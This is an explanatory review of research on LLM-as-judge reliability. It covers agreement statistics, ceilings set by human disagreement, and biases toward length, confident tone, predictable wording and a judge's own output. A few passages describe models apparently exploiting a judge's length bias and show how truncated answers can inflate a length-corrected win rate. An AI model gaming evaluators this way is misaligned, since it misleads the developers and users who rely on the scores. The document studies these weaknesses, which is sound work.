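# How reliably language models judge insight and novelty

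## Measuring whether a model's judgement matches people's

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue and answer other text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted or trained to score or compare texts. The user supplies the text, a description of the quality to look for and usually a scale, and the model returns a number or a choice, often with a short explanation. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a default for evaluating language tasks from translation to dialogue. LLM judging is fast and cheap, and anyone can change what the judge looks for by rewriting the prompt.

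One use of model judges is to filter research ideas. Software can generate thousands of ideas, more than people can read, so a judge scores them all and people see only the highest-scoring ones. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) tests automatic scorers for machine-written papers in this role. Examiners have also tried judges on student writing. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compares model scores with the average of two human graders' scores. Developers also use judges in training. They score a model's outputs with a judge, then adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A judge's mistakes do the most damage in training, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, even when the score is undeserved.

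Much of the evidence about LLM judges concerns general quality, meaning whether an answer is correct, clear, complete and responsive to the request, rather than insight or novelty. A text is insightful to the extent that it gives an informed reader a true and important understanding they lacked. An idea is novel to the extent that it differs, in a way that matters, from what people already know. A good encyclopedia article on plate tectonics has high quality but no novelty, and it offers a geologist no insight. A proposal to predict earthquakes from the positions of Saturn's moons may well be new, but it isn't insightful because it is false. A forty-year-old argument that specialists have forgotten can be insightful without being novel.

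A judge can assess much of a text's general quality from the text alone. Novelty depends on everything other people have written, and insightfulness depends on what an informed reader already understands. A judge with a good record on general quality may therefore still be poor at judging novelty and insightfulness, so those judgements need to be checked separately.

### Scores, comparisons and reference labels

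A model can judge texts pointwise, by scoring one at a time, or pairwise, by choosing the better of two. Scoring 100 ideas pointwise takes 100 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. The weakness of pointwise judging is central tendency, meaning that scores bunch in one part of the scale and rarely reach the extremes. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the bunching near the top. On a ten-point scale, responses that people had preferred often scored above 8, and rejected responses scored only slightly lower.

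Bunched scores produce ties, which don't help anyone choose between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison produced ties on 3.9%. Choosing by separate scores captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over picking at random, and choosing by direct comparison captured 61%. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many responses that it scored the same.

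Pairwise judging is prone to position bias, in which the verdict changes when the order of the two texts changes. A judge that always picks the first text would score 100% if the experimenter always put the better text first. The usual precaution is to run every pair in both orders, accept a verdict only if the same text wins both times, and count the rest as ties. This keeps position bias from being mistaken for skill, but it does not make the judge more discerning.

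Researchers score a model acting as judge against a reference label, which is a human verdict or a later outcome. The label may be one expert's rating, a panel's average, the votes of paid crowdworkers, the choices of ordinary readers, or a later event such as an experiment succeeding. These labels are not interchangeable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries rated by both experts and crowdworkers. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the crowd panel, so carelessness does not explain the gap, and the crowdworkers were rating something different from what the experts rated.

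The gap sometimes runs the other way. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets. On graded ratings, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The two groups mostly rated different material, so the comparison is less direct than Narayanan's. A model's agreement with humans is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were.

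### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the reference label. It is simple to understand but can easily overstate how well the judge performs. Suppose experts label 20 of 100 ideas insightful and a judge labels none insightful. Percent agreement is 80%, because the judge matches the experts on the other 80 ideas, even though it missed all 20 insightful ones.

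Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the experts label 80% of the ideas "not insightful" and the judge labels 100% that way, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is 0. A second judge labels 20 ideas insightful, 12 of which the experts also labeled insightful. It agrees with the experts on those 12 and on 72 of the others, for 84% agreement. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Percent agreement is only four points higher for this moderately good judge than for the useless one.

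*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, with 85% agreement. Raw agreement can also overstate the reliability of human raters. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated legal reasoning on five-point scales and were within one point of each other 87 to 91% of the time. But their Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles several raters and graded scales) was 0.09 for comprehensiveness.

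The usual measure for graded scores is correlation. Pearson's version measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, uses only the order of the items. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) shows why order matters with an example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If a marker gives those same marks in reverse, the mean and spread are exactly right, but the rank correlation is −1.

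But correlation doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, essay judges ranged from 30 points more generous than the human graders to 189 points harsher. This difference matters a great deal when applying a pass mark, though it hardly matters when picking the ten best ideas.

Pairwise ranking error is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the opposite order to the reference label, with a tie counting as half an error. Random guessing gives an error of 50%. Without ties, Kendall's tau, another common rank measure, is 1 minus twice this error. The way ties are counted can change the conclusion. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores ordered 67.6% of the untied pairs correctly, but 55.2% of all pairs when each tie counted as half correct.

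These measures can give different results for the same judge and all be correct. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark nine models' answers to trivia questions. Some judges with over 90% agreement still gave a model a total more than 10 points away from the human total. A crude rule that only checked whether the expected answer appeared somewhere in the response ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99).

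### How high agreement can go

Human agreement is how often, or how closely, two qualified people agree on the same items. A judge can agree with an expert more closely than two experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at 0.36, and each expert's scores combine a shared signal with independent noise of equal size. A judge that captured the shared signal exactly would then correlate with each expert at 0.6, the square root of 0.36.

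Suppose each expert's score is the sum of a part T that the experts share and some personal noise. Let T have variance t and the noise variance e. Two experts then correlate at

r = t / (t + e)

A judge whose scores equal T exactly, with no noise of its own, correlates with one expert at

t / √(t × (t + e)) = √(t / (t + e)) = √r

With r = 0.36, the ceiling is √0.36 = 0.6. It is higher than r because noise in both experts' ratings lowers the correlation between them, while only one expert's noise lowers the correlation between a perfect judge and an expert. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) has enough raters to check this rule on real data. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.393 on the fluency of language learners, so by the rule a single rater should correlate with T at √0.393 = 0.627. A single rater correlated at 0.621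 with the consensus of 80 raters, which is about as close to T as anyone can get.

When the label is an average of n experts, much of the noise cancels. The reliability of the average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another such panel, follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The ceiling becomes √R. A further expert, who still has personal noise, correlates with that average at √(r × R).

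| Two experts correlate at | Ceiling against one expert | Ceiling against the average of three | A fourth expert against that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The last column gives the fair human comparison for a judge scored against a panel average, but papers often use the wrong comparison. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares a judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts to the average correlation between two experts, which was 0.158. By the formulas above, any one of those experts would be expected to correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other fifteen, so an ordinary expert would also have looked superhuman by the paper's comparison.

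*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) scored LLM judges and human raters the same way on software tasks. Nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. An LLM judge reached 0.28 against the panel's median, while the students reached 0.40 when each was scored against the median of the other eight. The judge appears to beat the students only if its 0.28 is compared with their alpha among themselves, which was 0.23 but is a different measurement. With so few items, the students' lead over this judge could still be luck, but three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were clearly worse than the students, at 0.17 to 0.19.

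The square-root rule assumes that every expert's ratings contain the same shared part and the same amount of noise, and that the noise is independent from one expert to the next. Real panels break these assumptions. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) drops the requirement of equal noise but keeps independence. Cumlin tested the result by splitting panels in half. In one set of speech ratings, the squared ceiling predicted a correlation of 0.80 between the halves, which matched the observed correlation. Cumlin suggests having at least 50 items with three ratings each before trusting the estimate.

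Independence fails whenever experts influence each other. The SummEval experts rated in two rounds and could see their colleagues' first scores during the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, and conformity may explain some of that rise. Interchangeability fails when experts belong to rival schools. Two philosophers may each be perfectly consistent even though their ratings correlate at 0.2, and if a judge favours one school, its correlation with that school's members can exceed √r.

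A more basic limit, which no formula removes, is that T is whatever the experts share, even if they are wrong. If they all overrate polished prose, that bias is part of T, and a judge with the same bias gets credit for it. Both SummEval panels pass the usual reliability checks, as Narayanan points out, but they barely correlate with each other. High reliability shows that a panel is measuring something, which may not be insight.

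### Why a small error proves little

A common defence of LLM judges is that the judge differs from the experts no more than the experts differ from each other. Even a judge that gives every text the same score can meet this standard.

Suppose expert scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and two experts' scores correlate at r. If a judge always gives the mean score, its errors against an expert have standard deviation s. The difference between two experts' scores has standard deviation s × √(2 × (1 − r)). For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so the constant judge has a smaller average error than a second expert when 2 × (1 − r) is greater than 1, which means r is below 0.5. With s = 1.5 points and r = 0.2, the constant judge is off by 1.2 points on average and a second expert by 1.5. The constant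 judge's error is smaller because its score is always at the mean, while two experts' scores can fall far apart on either side of it.

Yeadon and colleagues had models mark physics essays. Adding marked examples to the prompt brought the models' average mark close to the human average and compressed their marks into a narrower range than the human marks, but their rank agreement with the human marks stayed near zero. Judged by their averages alone, the models would have seemed like reliable markers.

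Some model judges give nearly constant scores that are also far from the human average. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers, 5.4 to borderline ones and 6.8 to clear accepts. Two older open models, working from the text alone, gave each of these groups an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

More careful tests can also fail when experts barely agree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace one human label per item with the model's label and check whether agreement within the panel is preserved, allowing a small loss that grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed while human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. They advise using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A simpler way to catch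 a judge that gives everything a 6 is to report how well the judge ranks items alongside its error, as *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) does, because rank correlation is undefined when every score is the same.

### Controlled rewrites

Agreement measures cannot show why a judge prefers one text to another. If long essays score higher, the judge may be rewarding length, or the long essays may contain more. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) uses a constructed set of 210 short science answers in which the number of sentences correlated at 0.63 with the number of required points each answer contained. On that set, even a flawless judge's scores would correlate strongly with length.

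A bias is a change in score when the content stays the same. Length bias is a preference for longer text that its content does not justify. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output or text that resembles it. To test for a bias, researchers use a controlled rewrite, a second version of a text that changes its presentation and keeps its content. They score both versions, subtract, and average the difference over many texts. (Removing length by regression avoids the rewriting, but leaves in place whatever else separates long texts from short ones.)

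Suppose a judge gives 40 proposals an average score of 6.0, and gives versions padded with restatement to twice the length an average of 6.7. Any rewording might change scores a little, so the experimenter also scores paraphrases of the original length. If those average 6.1, about 0.6 points of the rise come from length. In a pairwise test, the experimenter shows the judge the original and the padded version together, in both orders. A judge without a length bias should call a tie or choose each about half the time. Repeated scoring also matters, because a model can score the same text differently on each run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimated that 23 to 42% of the variation in two small models' pointwise scores was noise between runs, enough to hide a half-point difference on a single text.

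It is hard to change a text's length or clarity without changing its content. A longer version easily picks up an extra example or definition, and then it deserves a higher score. If a language model does the rewriting, self-preference can also affect the score. Clarity is even harder to isolate, because insightfulness depends on what a reader comes to understand, and a clearer version of an argument may convey more. The best check is to have experts score both versions blind. If their scores rise as much as the judge's, the judge has no bias of its own, though it may share one with the experts.

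A judge that gives every answer the same score passes any test that changes only the presentation, so a second test is needed that changes the content and keeps the presentation the same. Zhu's answers allow this, because where an answer lacked a required point, Zhu usually put in a sentence of similar length on the same topic that said something else. When Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake, it was almost always too generous. It wrongly credited 10.4% of the missing points and overlooked only 0.1% of those present.

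### Restricted range

A test set has a restricted range when its items differ little in quality, and this lowers measured agreement even if the judge has not changed. For example, suppose experts rank eight ideas from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), and a judge swaps each pair of neighbours, ranking them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7. The rank correlation over all eight is 0.90, and the judge puts 4 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order. On only the best four ideas, the same judge's rank correlation drops to 0.60, with 2 of 6 pairs wrong, and on the best two it is −1 because the only pair is reversed.

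Experts also agree less on a shortlist, for the same reason. If the shared part of their scores has a standard deviation of 2 and their personal noise a standard deviation of 1, two experts correlate at 0.8. On a shortlist where the shared part has a standard deviation of only 0.5, they correlate at 0.2, and the highest correlation a judge can reach with one expert falls from 0.89 to 0.45. A judge's score on a shortlist therefore needs to be compared with how well experts agree on that same shortlist. The constant judge also does best on shortlists, because r is likely to be under 0.5 there.

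How much the answers differ in quality can greatly affect a judge's measured reliability. In simulations, Zhu held a judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only this spread in quality, and a standard reliability coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68. Landesberg's 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and the judge's near-perfect record on those inflated its overall results. His main test shows a less obvious form of inflation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels across all prompts, but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts draw better responses than others, and detecting that raises the overall correlation but doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to the same question.

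Selecting items by how much people disagree about them distorts the comparison in another way. On code summaries that divided the human raters, He and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo agreed with the raters far better than they agreed with each other. But when they put one of the raters in GPT-4-turbo's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater had a similar lead. Selecting items on which two people disagree guarantees that their agreement with each other will be low, so almost any third judge will seem better by comparison.

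## Answers changed only in length, confidence or wording

### Padding

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of length bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that an answer with five points made each point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 on 8.7%. All of the judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were able to declare one.

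GPT-4's low failure rate is weak evidence that it had no length bias, because the test was small and any attentive reader would have noticed the padding. A later version, GPT-4 Turbo, strongly favoured longer answers in AlpacaEval, where the extra length was less clumsy. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer with a baseline answer and gives the probability that the chatbot's is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

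GPT-4 Turbo also writes the baseline answers, so its win rate is 50% by definition. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked it to answer again, either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise answers and 64.3% with the detailed ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's ranking by adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for detail.

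### Removing length by regression

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

probability = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into 50%. The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so another hundred words make less difference when one answer is already much longer than the other. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In it, γ_x is the instruction's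 difficulty for the baseline, and the ψ terms let that difficulty affect each model differently.

Setting d to zero makes the whole length term zero, because tanh(0) = 0. The corrected win rate is the average of what remains, over all the instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

For example, suppose a model has θ_m − θ_b = −0.4 and φ = 1, and its answers are two standard deviations longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the instruction term, the regression predicts that it wins 64% of the time, since logistic(−0.4 + 0.96) = 0.64. With the length term set to zero, the predicted win rate falls to 40%, so the model beats the baseline only because its answers are longer.

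The correction made AlpacaEval much less sensitive to requests for detail or brevity. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the corrected one:

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

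In the raw scores, Claude 2.1's ordinary answers matched GPT-4's, and Claude scored far higher than GPT-4 when only Claude was asked for detail. After the correction, Claude's detailed answers only matched GPT-4's ordinary ones. Concise answers still score lower than ordinary ones, which may be partly deserved, because a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

The ranking changed as well. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose five. The largest falls were among open models trained on preference data, such as Snorkel's version of Mistral, which fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues think such models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

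The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement could be chance (p = 0.07), and Arena voters may themselves have a length bias.

A correction like this creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

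### Longer answers that deserve to win

A more basic objection to the regression is that a detailed answer may win because it contains more, in which case setting the length term to zero takes away credit it earned. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split win rates into a part unrelated to length and a part that reflects how much information an answer carries, and attributed most of the advantage of long answers to the information. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that longer answers on MT-Bench won more often with both human annotators and the LLM judge.

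Testing the objection requires both pairs in which the longer answer is merely padded and pairs in which the shorter answer is missing something. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (2026), not to be confused with the paper by Thakur and colleagues, used both. On padded pairs, two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the longer answer, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude leaned toward the shorter answer (−0.12). When one answer had been cut short, every judge picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

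The second result is weak evidence that Gemini and Llama respond to content, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every one of those pairs right. Claude and GPT-4o chose the longer answer when it was more complete but not when it was only padded, so they must have been responding to the content. The objection therefore holds for only some of the judges.

Length bias relative to human raters varies just as much. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Leaving out the three least valid judges raised the average bias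 from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so poor judging alone doesn't explain the bias.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) counted the cases where a judge disagreed with people about long answers to questions. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its 419 disagreements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 248 of 432. The paper concludes that both judges may prefer long answers, but these counts don't establish a bias, because purely random mistakes would give the same split if people had chosen the shorter answer in 57 to 59% of all pairs.

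Some reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score answers, favour longer answers, while others favour shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models scored a correct solution to a maths problem above an incorrect one. A model based on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For a Llama-based model from AllenAI, the figures were 56.2% and 81.2%. Applying a standard penalty for length to both would make the AllenAI model worse, because it already favours concise answers.

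Length bias does the most harm when the answers are close in quality. *AudioJudge* (2025) gave judges pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every judge preferred the longer one. The judges still ranked the competing systems in nearly the right order (rank correlation above 0.9), partly because only about a fifth of the pairs were that close. When someone is choosing the best of ten good ideas, most pairs are close, so length bias may affect the result more.

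These 2025 and 2026 papers mostly tested judges from 2024 and 2025. Even judges from the same period differ in the direction of their bias, so the results are a poor guide to how a newer judge will score answers. Testing the newer judge on a few dozen padded and shortened pairs would be a better guide.

### Confident and hedged answers

An epistemic marker is a phrase that expresses how sure the speaker is, such as "certainly" or "I'm not sure". In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added these markers to answers without changing the answers' claims. They used the 20 most common expressions of certainty in LLM output and the 20 most common expressions of uncertainty. GPT-4o worked the markers into the text, and people checked that the results read naturally.

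In one test, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a single answer, and only had to mark whether the answer matched the reference. Adding an expression of certainty or uncertainty to an answer doesn't change whether it matches. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% when they expressed certainty and 73.7% when they expressed uncertainty. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of plain correct answers but 47.8% of hedged ones. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, accepting 86.5% of plain correct answers and 88.5% of hedged ones. GPT-4o rejected hedged answers more often whether they were right or wrong, so its rejection rate for wrong answers also rose, from 82.1% to 88.6%.

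In another test, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, with the pair shown in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both answers were plain, 90.9% when only the correct answer expressed certainty and 88.3% when only the correct answer was hedged. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% with plain answers to 46.8% with a hedged correct answer, which is worse than guessing. Most of the judges preferred plain answers to confident ones, and confident answers to hedged ones.

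The penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to its answers, it won 22.8%. Relying on that judge would discourage a developer from building a model that expresses uncertainty.

Hedged answers also scored lower in later tests. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), LLMs scored job interview answers. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model tested scored confident answers higher on average. We can't tell from this gap alone whether the models rewarded confidence or penalized hedging, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest they penalized hedging.

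*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers more assertive and measured how much the probability of each verdict moved in the expected direction. Depending on the model, the shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt, 8 to 14 points with a second prompt, and at most 2 points with a third. According to the paper, the second prompt produced the largest shift because it has the judge rate qualities such as fluency and authority, and an assertive tone inflates those ratings. A prompt that asks for more careful grading can therefore make this bias worse.

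### People and assertive text

Hedging made little difference to human annotators who had the correct answer. Lee and colleagues had annotators mark 100 of the study's answers against the reference, and accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

Without a reference answer, people do much worse. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five LLMs to respond to requests cautiously, authoritatively, or with no instruction about tone. They then asked crowdworkers to mark whether each response contained a factual error, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of responses themselves.

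| Tone requested | Responses in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. These were new responses rather than controlled rewrites, so the content changed along with the tone. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong, which can explain why the true error rate differs between the rows, but not why crowdworkers put the rows in the opposite order. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are only an estimate of the truth.

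If crowdworkers' verdicts serve as the reference label, a judge that misses errors will look better than one that catches them. On the authoritative responses, a judge that never reported a factual error would agree with the crowdworkers about 98% of the time, while one that reported exactly the errors the researchers found would agree at most 78% of the time. Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality, so training models on such ratings may teach them to sound confident.

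Effort probably explains the difference between the two groups of human raters. Checking an unfamiliar claim takes longer than comparing an answer with a reference, so a rater in a hurry may judge the claim by its tone. No reference answer exists for how insightful an argument is, so human labels for insight are more likely to reflect tone than labels for trivia answers are, unless the raters know the subject well enough to notice errors without looking them up.

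### Predictable wording

Fluent wording is harder to isolate than length or confidence, and researchers usually study a related quantity that they can compute. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and at 1/20 it would be 20. Smooth, conventional prose has low perplexity. Bad grammar raises it, but so do unusual words and unexpected claims. A judge that favours predictable text might therefore also mark down text for saying something new, although the experiments below did not test this.

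In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared how often six open models and human voters chose each response in pairs of chatbot responses. For each model, they sorted the pairs by the difference in the responses' perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to that model. Nearly all the models favoured the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than the voters. Models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families showed the same pattern.

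This could explain self-preference, because a model's own output tends to be predictable to it. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the models chose a response about equally often whether or not they had written it, which suggests that authorship itself had little effect on their choices. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the explanation remains untested for the model with the largest self-preference in their study.

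### Recognition and self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, propose instead that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They used news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

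Training could have changed the models' preferences in some other way, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of summaries. These models showed the same relationship between recognising their own summaries and preferring them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the other model's summary when it carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

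The two explanations are compatible. A model might recognise its own text because it finds the text predictable, and Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation they found doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

The size of self-preference depends heavily on the human labels. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but they had too little data to say whether this was bias. In Wataoka and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. The study takes the difference, 0.52, as its measure of self-preference.

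Noisy human votes alone can produce a gap of that size. Suppose the judge's own response is truly better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and voters get 10% of pairs wrong. The voters then choose the judge's response 820 times and are right in 810 of them, but they choose the other response 180 times and are right in only 90. A perfect judge with no self-preference would agree with the voters 99% of the time when they chose its response and 50% of the time when they chose the other, a difference of 0.49. Voters preferred GPT-4 in about 88% of its pairs, making it by far the strongest model in the comparison by their count, so noisy votes could explain at least part of its 0.52 gap.

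Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided the problem in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by using requirements that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. For outputs that fail a requirement, they divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

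On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and the two larger Gemma models' ratios were close to 1. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes were disproportionately about its own work. GPT-5 may misunderstand a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it marks it, so its high ratio need not reflect favouritism. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

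Pombal and colleagues then tested judges on medical conversations, where many of the criteria are matters of opinion. They had no program to check the answers there, so they treated the majority verdict of five judges as correct. GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points, while some judges, including both Llama models, were harsher on themselves than on others. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. In a separate test on the simple instructions, judges favored their own outputs much more when choosing between two outputs than when checking each one against a list of requirements. Insight is also a matter of opinion, and users often judge it by comparing pairs, so both findings are reasons not to let a model judge its own ideas.

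A panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests but did not remove it. A biased judge may still rank models correctly if the models differ enough. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order.

### Length, structure, jargon and vagueness compared

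The experiments so far mostly test one feature at a time, using different methods. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used one method to test five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It tested four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and had people judge the same pairs of answers as the models.

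GPT-4o produced each pair by rewriting a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewriting the result to reduce that feature. Each pair consists of the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should affect both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

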